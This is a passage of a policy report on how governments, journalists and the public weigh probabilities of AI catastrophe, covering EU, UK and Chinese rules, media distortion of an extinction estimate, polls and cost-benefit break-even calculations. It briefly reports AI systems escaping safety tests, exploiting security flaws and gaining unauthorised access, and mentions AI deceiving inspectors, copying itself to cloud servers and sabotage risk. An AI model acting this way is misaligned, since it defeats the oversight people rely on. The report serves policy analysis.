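According to the same analysis, the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans and only required developers to explain *whether* and how they manage the risks. Publishing the plans lets outsiders criticise weak ones, but doesn't guarantee that developers will write good ones. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

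### Europe's forecasts of capability

The European Union asks AI companies for a forecast, mainly of what their models will be able to do. The request is in its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Those who don't sign it must show this in some other way.

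The Code covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. As Zhang and colleagues explain, companies sort models into risk tiers by their measurable abilities. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and companies estimate when they will build a model that reaches it, which gives officials time to prepare.

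The Code also calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but companies can give these in words or as a score, so they can comply without publishing a percentage.

A forecast of capability is much easier to check than a probability of catastrophe. If a company expects to reach the next tier in 2029 and reaches it in 2027, the forecast was clearly wrong. Officials should still leave a margin for error. The biosecurity forecasters who expected AI to match a team of virologists only after 2030 were wrong by more than five years. Company staff know more about their own models than those forecasters did, but they may prefer to forecast a late date because it puts off new duties.

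The Code requires companies to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The AI Act is backed by the threat of large fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

### The call for global rules

In September 2026, the European Commission argued that European rules weren't enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, called for global rules on AI risks, according to Sabah's *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish news report. Constantin notes that the call came shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. On September 16, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models in her annual State of the Union speech (Euronews'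 *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)).

Six days later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries issued a joint statement with the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they wanted mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

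In Stanciuc's account, the case for action rests on recent incidents rather than a probability. AI systems had escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Countries can agree that these incidents happened even if they disagree about the chance of extinction. But such incidents are far from an irreversible loss of control, and they don't by themselves show how likely one is.

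The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India didn't sign. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the proposed body could do little without those two countries. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen promised in October to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance. The Commission was also facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its AI Act enforcement.

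### Britain's two-year horizon

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could affect the country. For each risk, officials describe a plausible worst case and score its impact from 1 to 5 and its likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). Officials can then compare a flood with a terrorist attack on a single chart.

Advanced AI doesn't fit this system well. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) reports that the underlying assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The assessment treats AI as a chronic driver, a long-term trend that makes other dangers worse, rather than as a possible emergency in itself.

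The two-year limit is a bigger obstacle than the minimum likelihood, because many people who worry about AI expect the greatest danger to come later. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 are above the minimum likelihood if the risk is spread evenly over the years. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes an annual risk of about 1 in 20,000, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,600.

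A longer horizon wouldn't by itself make the register informative about AI. Over two years, those forecasts come to about 0.01% and 0.08%, so both would get the lowest score, and a minister looking at the chart wouldn't see that they differ by a factor of eight.

A high place on the register hasn't guaranteed good preparation either. Pandemic influenza was at the top from 2008 to 2020, but planners hadn't anticipated a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to test what they can do across many scenarios, without ranking them by likelihood. For instance, a government could check who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented cloud computers today, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to shut the model down.

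In a small trial of this approach, existing institutions looked better able to handle biological and cyber attacks than a loss of control. The researchers put little weight on the results because they rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings each. The UK already does a version of this exercise for emergencies in general, and its 2026 assessment covered 23 national capabilities.

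In its 2024 report *Large language models and generative AI*, a House of Lords committee recommended that AI have its own risk register, aligned with the national assessment, and that safety tests be mandatory for high-risk models. The committee also judged it "almost certain" that existential risks wouldn't materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they wouldn't within ten.

British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80% to 90%. On that scale, the committee's second forecast would leave a 10% to 20% chance of an existential risk materialising within a decade, which is far above most survey estimates and probably less reassuring than the committee intended.

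Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, although his government hadn't signed the statement by the 21 countries.

### AI in China's emergency plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe and controllable.

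In September 2025 TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued guidelines for generative AI that divide incidents into four levels of severity and the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery. A separate, non-binding framework mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It grades risks by how people use an AI system, the scale of that use and how intelligent the system is. None of these three criteria is a probability, though each could affect how likely a harm is.

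Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's binding rules on AI mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophe. Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment before release, but the assessment covers matters such as discrimination and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues recommend compulsory tests for catastrophic risks, along with safety frameworks like those in California and Europe. They define an AI catastrophe as involving at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with both California's SB 53 and the top tier of China's natural disaster plan.

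Chinese warnings about AI have since become more dramatic. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. "Could" is compatible with almost any probability, and an essay isn't a regulation. But its publication in such an official journal is some evidence against the American assumption that Beijing would have no interest in a deal to slow AI down, though it doesn't show that China would accept one.

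### Disagreement in the international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is meant to inform all these governments. It describes in words how experts disagree about loss of control and gives no probability of its own. The previous edition, published in January 2025, distinguished three views: that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that its likelihood is modest but its severity justifies attention.

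That description is fair to each camp, and a panel of experts from many countries would have trouble agreeing on a single figure. But "modest" could mean 0.4% to one reader and 10% to another. The report could avoid this ambiguity by listing several groups' estimates, with their definitions and deadlines, without endorsing any.

### The approaches compared

| Body | Event defined | Likelihood stated? | Duty that follows |
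|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress and Department of Homeland Security | Significant harm to human civilization worldwide | Congress required estimates; the assessment gives none for AI | Report every ten years and plan for civilians' needs |
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, but the risk must be "foreseeable and material" | Developers publish frameworks, summarise assessments and report incidents |
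| European Union | Four kinds of catastrophic risk | Companies estimate it, in numbers or words | Signatories test models, forecast the next risk tier and report incidents |
| United Kingdom | A plausible worst case for each emergency | Yes for emergencies, but AI is a chronic driver | Officials use the scores in emergency planning |
| China | AI security incidents, at four levels of severity | No | Officials monitor and prepare; providers follow guidelines |
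| 21 countries and the European Commission | AI capabilities that cross agreed thresholds | No | None yet; the signatories propose testing and an international body |
| International AI Safety Report | Loss of control | Only in words | None |

Thresholds based on what AI can do let officials act without agreeing on a probability, but someone still has to choose the threshold based on how dangerous the ability seems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

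For example, the experts' conditional forecasts about the virology test would have given a regulator good reason to require new safeguards once AI passed it. But a survey after AI passed found no increase in the estimated risk of an epidemic, so the regulator would have had to decide whether the safeguards were still justified.

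## How journalists and the public interpret the numbers

Most governments avoid giving a probability of AI catastrophe, but on September 9, 2026, news sites in several countries published an estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. As people repeated the estimate, they changed its time frame and conditions, and even attributed it to someone else.

### How one estimate changed

In a reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Hubinger agreed that AI developers believe AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). This was one person's estimate of the chance that AI will kill every human by about September 2036.

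It is less clear what evidence Hubinger based his 10% estimate on. According to Gaydio, a British radio station, he thought the risk from present models was low and worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Hubinger helped review, had argued for a similar view of the company's earlier models. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models in use in summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Hubinger gave no such analysis for his 10%, and GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, noted that he didn't explain how AI might kill everyone.

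Even careful headlines were ambiguous. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is close to Hubinger's wording. Read literally, though, it describes a more than 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than the same chance that it does. Hubinger probably meant the stronger claim, but his post was ambiguous too.

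Other writers changed the estimate more. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) left out "more than", and its summary added "without proper safeguards". The addition made the estimate conditional, so a reader who expects good safeguards could largely ignore it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance", which would also be true of a one-in-a-billion chance.

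*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) has a headline that combined two people's statements into a forecast neither had made. Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade but given no probability, while Hubinger had given a probability with a later deadline. If the risk is 10% over ten years and the same every month, it is only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the stated near-term risk. The article correctly attributes the figure to Hubinger, but many people read only headlines.

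Care2's petition to three senators, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, attributes Hubinger's estimate to a group. The petition, which had more than 29,000 signatures, doesn't name him or give his deadline, and it also uses the date 2030. A senator could reasonably conclude that 10% was the usual view in the industry. Someone might support the binding safety laws it asks for even if the estimate were 1%, but the senator would still have a mistaken idea of how much experts agree.

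The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Hubinger's post accurately but changed its meaning. His article, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treats the estimate as a company's admission that it is building a weapon of mass destruction. Hubinger was making a forecast, not a threat, and had written "personally"; his colleague Samuel Marks, who made a similar statement, said he wasn't speaking for Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. But Newport is right to ask why people who believe this number continue to build the technology, and that question would still matter if the number were too high.

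### Would you board the plane?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that AI researchers and the public understand probabilities differently. A 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" within an AI company, but people outside hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

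The public's interpretation seems more reasonable. A subjective probability is meant to guide decisions, so someone who really means 10% should be about as alarmed as passengers told that their plane has a 10% chance of crashing. Someone who only means "I don't know" could say that, or give a range. However, unlike AI forecasters, Boeing's engineers have crash records and test results to work from.

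The same article lists Hubinger's figure with a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Things could go really badly without human extinction, and the article gives no deadline for Hinton's figure or Amodei's. The list therefore doesn't show that Amodei is the most pessimistic of the three, though a reader might conclude that he is.

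Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) compared the estimate with the chance that the New York Jets, an American football team, would reach the playoffs. The comparison gives readers a sense of the number's size, but it may also give them too much confidence in it, because football forecasters can check their methods against the results of past seasons, and there is no similar record for human extinction from AI.

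### "Half of AI researchers"

The plane comparison is older than Hubinger's post. In a March 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers had given it a 10% chance of crashing. They then reported that half of more than 700 AI researchers had put the chance of human extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, from AI at 10% or more. The survey's organisers had asked only some of the 700 that question.

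This statistic leaves out the wording of the question and the response rate. In the larger survey that the same organisers ran later in 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% depending on the wording, and most of the researchers they contacted didn't answer.

The choice of 10% as the cut-off also affects the result. Many respondents will have written exactly 10%, so a journalist who reported the share giving *more* than 10% would have had a smaller figure. A journalist could also have accurately reported that 53% of respondents to the main question gave less than 10%. "Half of AI researchers" is a fair summary of how common serious concern was among respondents, but it doesn't show that half of the field had evidence comparable to an engineer's evidence about a plane.

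### Demands for proof

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini, a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that the post was vague and offered no documents, examples or proposed laws. The journalist Taylor Lorenz thought such vagueness would increase fear and lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, another AI reporter, pointed out that Coxon hadn't revealed any non-public information about the companies' practices.

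Forlini's criticism applies better to Coxon's accusation that companies are behaving irresponsibly than to Hubinger's forecast. Internal emails could show that a company ignored a warning, and a regulator could act on that, but no leaked document could show that the chance of extinction is 10% rather than 1%.

Some critics thought even the event was undefined. Marks had written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad and what exactly the hazard is. If AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus. Someone might have designed it later without AI, so Benthall would put more effort into public health and laws against making such viruses.

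That is sensible advice for engineered pandemics, and it would be useful whatever the risk from AI. But if AI brings the virus forward by ten years, governments have ten fewer years to prepare. Better public health would also do little about an AI system that people can't control, the danger Hubinger emphasised.

### Warnings and share prices

Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that many people called the post a blunder or "fear marketing". The marketing charge rests on the idea that a technology that could end the world must be powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of it might be "PR and marketing". She also said she would plead with investors not to invest in such a company.

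Hall's second comment shows why using fear to sell shares is risky. According to Duprey's *Chamath Palihapitiya* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the warning could make the sale fail. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) considers fear of extinction as a risk for investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The company then repeated the warning to investors. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reports that the draft prospectus had 80 pages of risks. The warning is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe, since securities law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, and the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).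 The warnings clearly didn't ruin the sale, but nobody knows whether the shares would have sold for more or less without them.

Critics also suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would burden their smaller rivals. In the comments on Newport's essay, one reader argued that building advanced AI already takes so much capital that the rules would make little difference. Another replied that anyone can buy computing power, but a start-up would also need an expensive legal department that specialises in AI rules. The effect on smaller companies probably depends on the rule. Compulsory paperwork costs a small company a larger share of its income, while a pause on the most advanced models would mainly hurt the leading companies.

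Coxon gave up his shares and Amodei delayed his own company's next model, which both count against a commercial motive. But Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that critics say Anthropic has retreated from its promises on regulation. The *Financial Times* also reported that the company had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Refusing a limit that is already available would make Anthropic's call for limits less convincing.

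Another reply, from Axios, is that dozens of people at the leading AI companies sounded increasingly worried in conversations with its reporters over several months. This suggests the fear is sincere, although people who talk to reporters may still expect to influence the coverage. Better evidence comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which academics and people in industry gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. A commercial motive might explain why someone publicises a high estimate at a particular time, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high.

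### Do extinction stories distract people?

Some researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, object to extinction warnings because they fear that people who worry about extinction will stop worrying about discrimination or misinformation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, published in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits.

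Reading headlines about catastrophe made study participants more concerned about it, but not less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that worrying about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms.

Evidence that people can worry about two things at once applies less well to newspapers and governments, because an editor has one front page and a legislature has limited time. To find out whether extinction stories crowd out other subjects there, researchers would need to study what editors publish and what committees discuss.

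The participants read headlines, not competing probabilities, so the experiments also can't show how people would respond to seeing Hubinger's 10% next to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. No published experiment seems to have tested this. People might settle on a number in between, trust whichever source they already liked, or decide that nobody knows the risk. Each reaction would require a different way of reporting the figures.

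### Concern, likelihood and priority

Opinion polls about AI risk often measure different things. The results below come from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

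| What people were asked about | Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| Their two most important political issues | AI is one of them | 6% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| The speed of AI development | "Too fast" | 64% | AP-NORC, October 2026 |

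The first two results are compatible because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A homeowner may think a fire very unlikely and still be concerned enough to buy insurance. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey illustrates the difference between concern and estimated likelihood, since members of the public gave a lower probability than experts that AI would cause a serious harm event by 2050.

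It is harder to explain why so few people who think extinction is likely treat AI as a major political issue. In the poll that Jain describes, 25% of the 3,008 registered voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did rank AI that high, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought it likely. Among all other voters, about one in 18 ranked AI in the top two, and the difference may be due to rounding.

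"Don't care", the phrase in Jain's title, is only one possible explanation. Some voters may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have answered a strange question quickly and not thought about it since. The poll took place three months before the September warnings, so AI may now be a higher priority.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to "prioritize" keeping AI under human control. That word can mislead, because the AP-NORC poll asked how important this goal was, and people could call several goals very important without choosing between them. About as many said protecting workers was very important. The order of the answers is still informative, since slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, the main reason President Trump gives for not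 slowing down.

The September warnings don't seem to have greatly increased the share of people who want AI to slow down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of Americans already held that view in February. The comparison with AP-NORC's 64% is rough, because 16% of the people in Pew's survey answered "not sure", while AP-NORC's three published answers account for almost everyone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that wanting AI to slow down isn't the same as wanting it to stop.

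Concern about human extinction from AI has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% of liberals in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so differences in politics or news sources probably affected how people interpreted those advances.

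Journalists often exaggerate poll results, as they do forecasts. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) uses "fear" for what appears to be a Quinnipiac result that 73% were "concerned". *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports another September poll, in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) seems to describe the same poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

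Politicians who read only these headlines could overestimate how much the risk of extinction affects votes. The people interviewed for the AP-NORC story had more immediate concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Quinnipiac's respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A candidate could win votes from both groups with a plan that addressed jobs and misuse but not loss of control.

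## Deciding what to do when the estimates disagree

A minister may have to decide on a safeguard when one adviser puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if the safeguard is worth its cost at both figures or at neither. To check, the minister can calculate the probability at which the safeguard's expected benefit equals its cost, and see whether both estimates fall on the same side of it.

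### The break-even probability

Suppose an AI catastrophe in the next ten years would kill a million people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the loss would be $10 trillion. A proposed measure would cost $5 billion and cut the risk by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%.

| Risk without the measure | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
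| 0.1% | $1 billion | −$4 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $95 billion |

If the measure costs $C$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk of a loss $L$, it breaks even at a probability of

$$p^* = \frac{C}{r \times L} = \frac{\$5\text{ billion}}{0.1 \times \$10\text{ trillion}} = 0.5\%.$$

An adviser who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 10% should therefore both recommend the measure. The minister only has to judge whether the risk is above 0.5%, which is easier than settling on a single estimate.

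At a cost of $20 billion, the measure would break even if the risk were 2%, so the decision could depend on how the minister combines the advisers' estimates. If three equally credible advisers put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the mean is 3.7% and the median is 1%. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected losses, so the minister should pay for the measure. But without the highest estimate the mean would be only 0.55%, so the case for paying depends almost entirely on one adviser.

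The assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk needs as much scrutiny as the risk estimate. If it removed only a hundredth, the $5 billion version would break even at a risk of 5%. People who disagree about the risk may also disagree about the remedy. Someone may put the risk at 10% because they expect AI systems to deceive their inspectors, and so think that inspections would remove only a hundredth of it. Someone else may put the risk at 1% and expect inspections to remove a tenth of it. Both would value the inspections at $10 billion.

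### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

His main example assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

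On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Change from the main example | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
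| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the other uncertain quantities over wide ranges. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

Solving his equation shows that spending becomes worthwhile at a ten-year risk of about 0.24%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. If the risk is spread evenly over those years, the superforecasters' figure is about 0.05% per decade, which would justify no spending in this model. The experts' figure is nearly 0.4% per decade, which would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year.

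The least certain assumption is how much risk the money would remove. Covid-19 offers a benchmark for what people will give up to avoid death, but there is no similar benchmark for how much a billion dollars of AI safety research would reduce the risk. The model also treats all spending as one programme, so an unusually cheap and effective safeguard could be worth funding even when the model's optimal spending is zero.

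Jones doesn't need to count future generations to reach a large figure. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They say one argument for longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, would instead require people alive now to make even extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. They think this makes the argument unsuitable as a guide for democratic governments.

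The break-even formula can justify extreme costs because the break-even probability falls toward zero as the loss $L$ grows. Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad should therefore accept any cost to reduce even a negligible risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe. Jones's model avoids this problem by giving each life a finite value, but the answer then depends on the disputed probability.

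### How much risk is tolerable

Regulators in some industries set a limit on risk instead of weighing costs and benefits in each case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A common principle in safety regulation is that operators should reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

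These limits combine engineering with a judgment about what people will accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) reports that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the field, considered the two inseparable. People's judgments about AI differ. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

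A fixed limit on risk doesn't settle the disagreement, because the forecasts fall on either side of it. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. Under the British nuclear standard, the superforecasters' forecast (about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly to 2100) would be tolerable if nobody could reasonably reduce the risk further, but the AI experts' forecast (about 1 in 2,600) would be unacceptable.

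A limit on each person's risk is also a poor guide to disasters that kill many people. The 2026 Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that many risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, one of its authors, made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). But if the catastrophe kills a million people out of eight billion, the average person's risk is about 1 in 400,000 a year, well within the nuclear limit. Risk specialists therefore assess *societal risk*, the chance of an event with many deaths, separately from the risk to an individual. If a limit on societal risk ruled out a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of extinction, both groups' forecasts would be unacceptable.

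Another option, which aviation regulators use when they can't calculate a probability, is to require particular design features or reliability tests. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, exempts equipment such as emergency lighting from the usual probability analysis because so many things can lead to an evacuation that the agency can't determine the probabilities. Elsewhere, the agency adds a rule against designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems.

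An AI regulator could copy both ideas, for example by requiring that no single employee be able to release or steal a model. It could do this without agreement on the chance of extinction, but it would need to know which features make AI safer, and there is much less evidence about that than about emergency lighting.

AI companies mostly base their limits on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that this often neglects outside conditions, such as how many people want to misuse the model. Companies also increasingly judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Small increases can then compound. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

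### Measures that help at any probability

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the probabilities are too unreliable for policy, advise governments to choose measures that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Incident reporting is a good candidate, because it would also help prevent fraud and ordinary accidents. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, between 70% and 91% agreed, depending on the kind of risk, that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it. For whistleblower protections, the range was 66% to 75%.

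A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is *high*. A policy can pass the essay's test and still be far too weak if it is. Suppose a government again faces a possible loss of $10 trillion and must choose between two policies. A reporting rule costs $0.5 billion, cuts the risk by a twentieth and prevents $1 billion of everyday harm. A long pause in AI development costs $200 billion in lost benefits and cuts the risk by half.

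| Benefit minus cost | 0.1% risk | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Long pause | −$195 billion | −$150 billion | $300 billion |

The reporting rule is worth having at every level of risk, but the pause only if the risk is above 4%. If the risk is 10%, however, a government that chose the reporting rule over the pause would give up about $250 billion.

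A government that treats the three levels as equally likely should choose the reporting rule, because it has an average net benefit of $19 billion, while the pause has an average net loss of $15 billion. A government that wants to limit its largest possible regret should choose the pause, because its worst mistake would cost $196 billion instead of $250 billion. Ministers who refuse to assign probabilities still have to choose a decision rule, and they may also disagree about which one to use.

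Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the example because they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. If they are right, the pause is a mistake whichever risk estimate is correct.

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare without ranking risks by likelihood. In a small trial, they compared several decision rules for doing this. Most of the rules ranked the same abilities near the top, especially mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The order changed when the researchers counted only abilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis. Mobilising institutions would do so in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use would do so in 32%, the highest share. The ratings are too few to rely on, but they illustrate the objection that the most widely useful measures may not be the ones that stop a catastrophe.

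Experts in the Delphi study thought that "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts would lower the five-year chance of a catastrophe caused by dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and of one caused by competition between developers from 16.6% to 7%. If they are roughly right, governments should take these measures first, then debate whether the remaining risk justifies more expensive ones.

### What RAND's experts thought was practical

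An effective measure is little use if nobody will adopt it. For the RAND report *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a Delphi study in which 24 US experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The study took place online over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts judged whether each category was desirable and feasible, and whether it would give developers an incentive to make a catastrophe less likely.

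| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Government restrictions on particular actors |
| | Mandatory safety standards |

The experts weren't very optimistic about any of the categories. They rated most as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the final round they doubted the feasibility of most even more. They thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore recommend steps that don't depend on the federal government, and suggest improving them with well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

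Mandatory audits rank low in the RAND ranking, yet in the survey of 76 experts, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before a model's release would reduce risk, and 98% thought them technically feasible. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a technically feasible audit may still be politically impossible, and the survey had no question specifically about making audits compulsory. The RAND ranking is therefore useful for deciding which proposal to promote, but it is weaker evidence about which would prevent the most harm.

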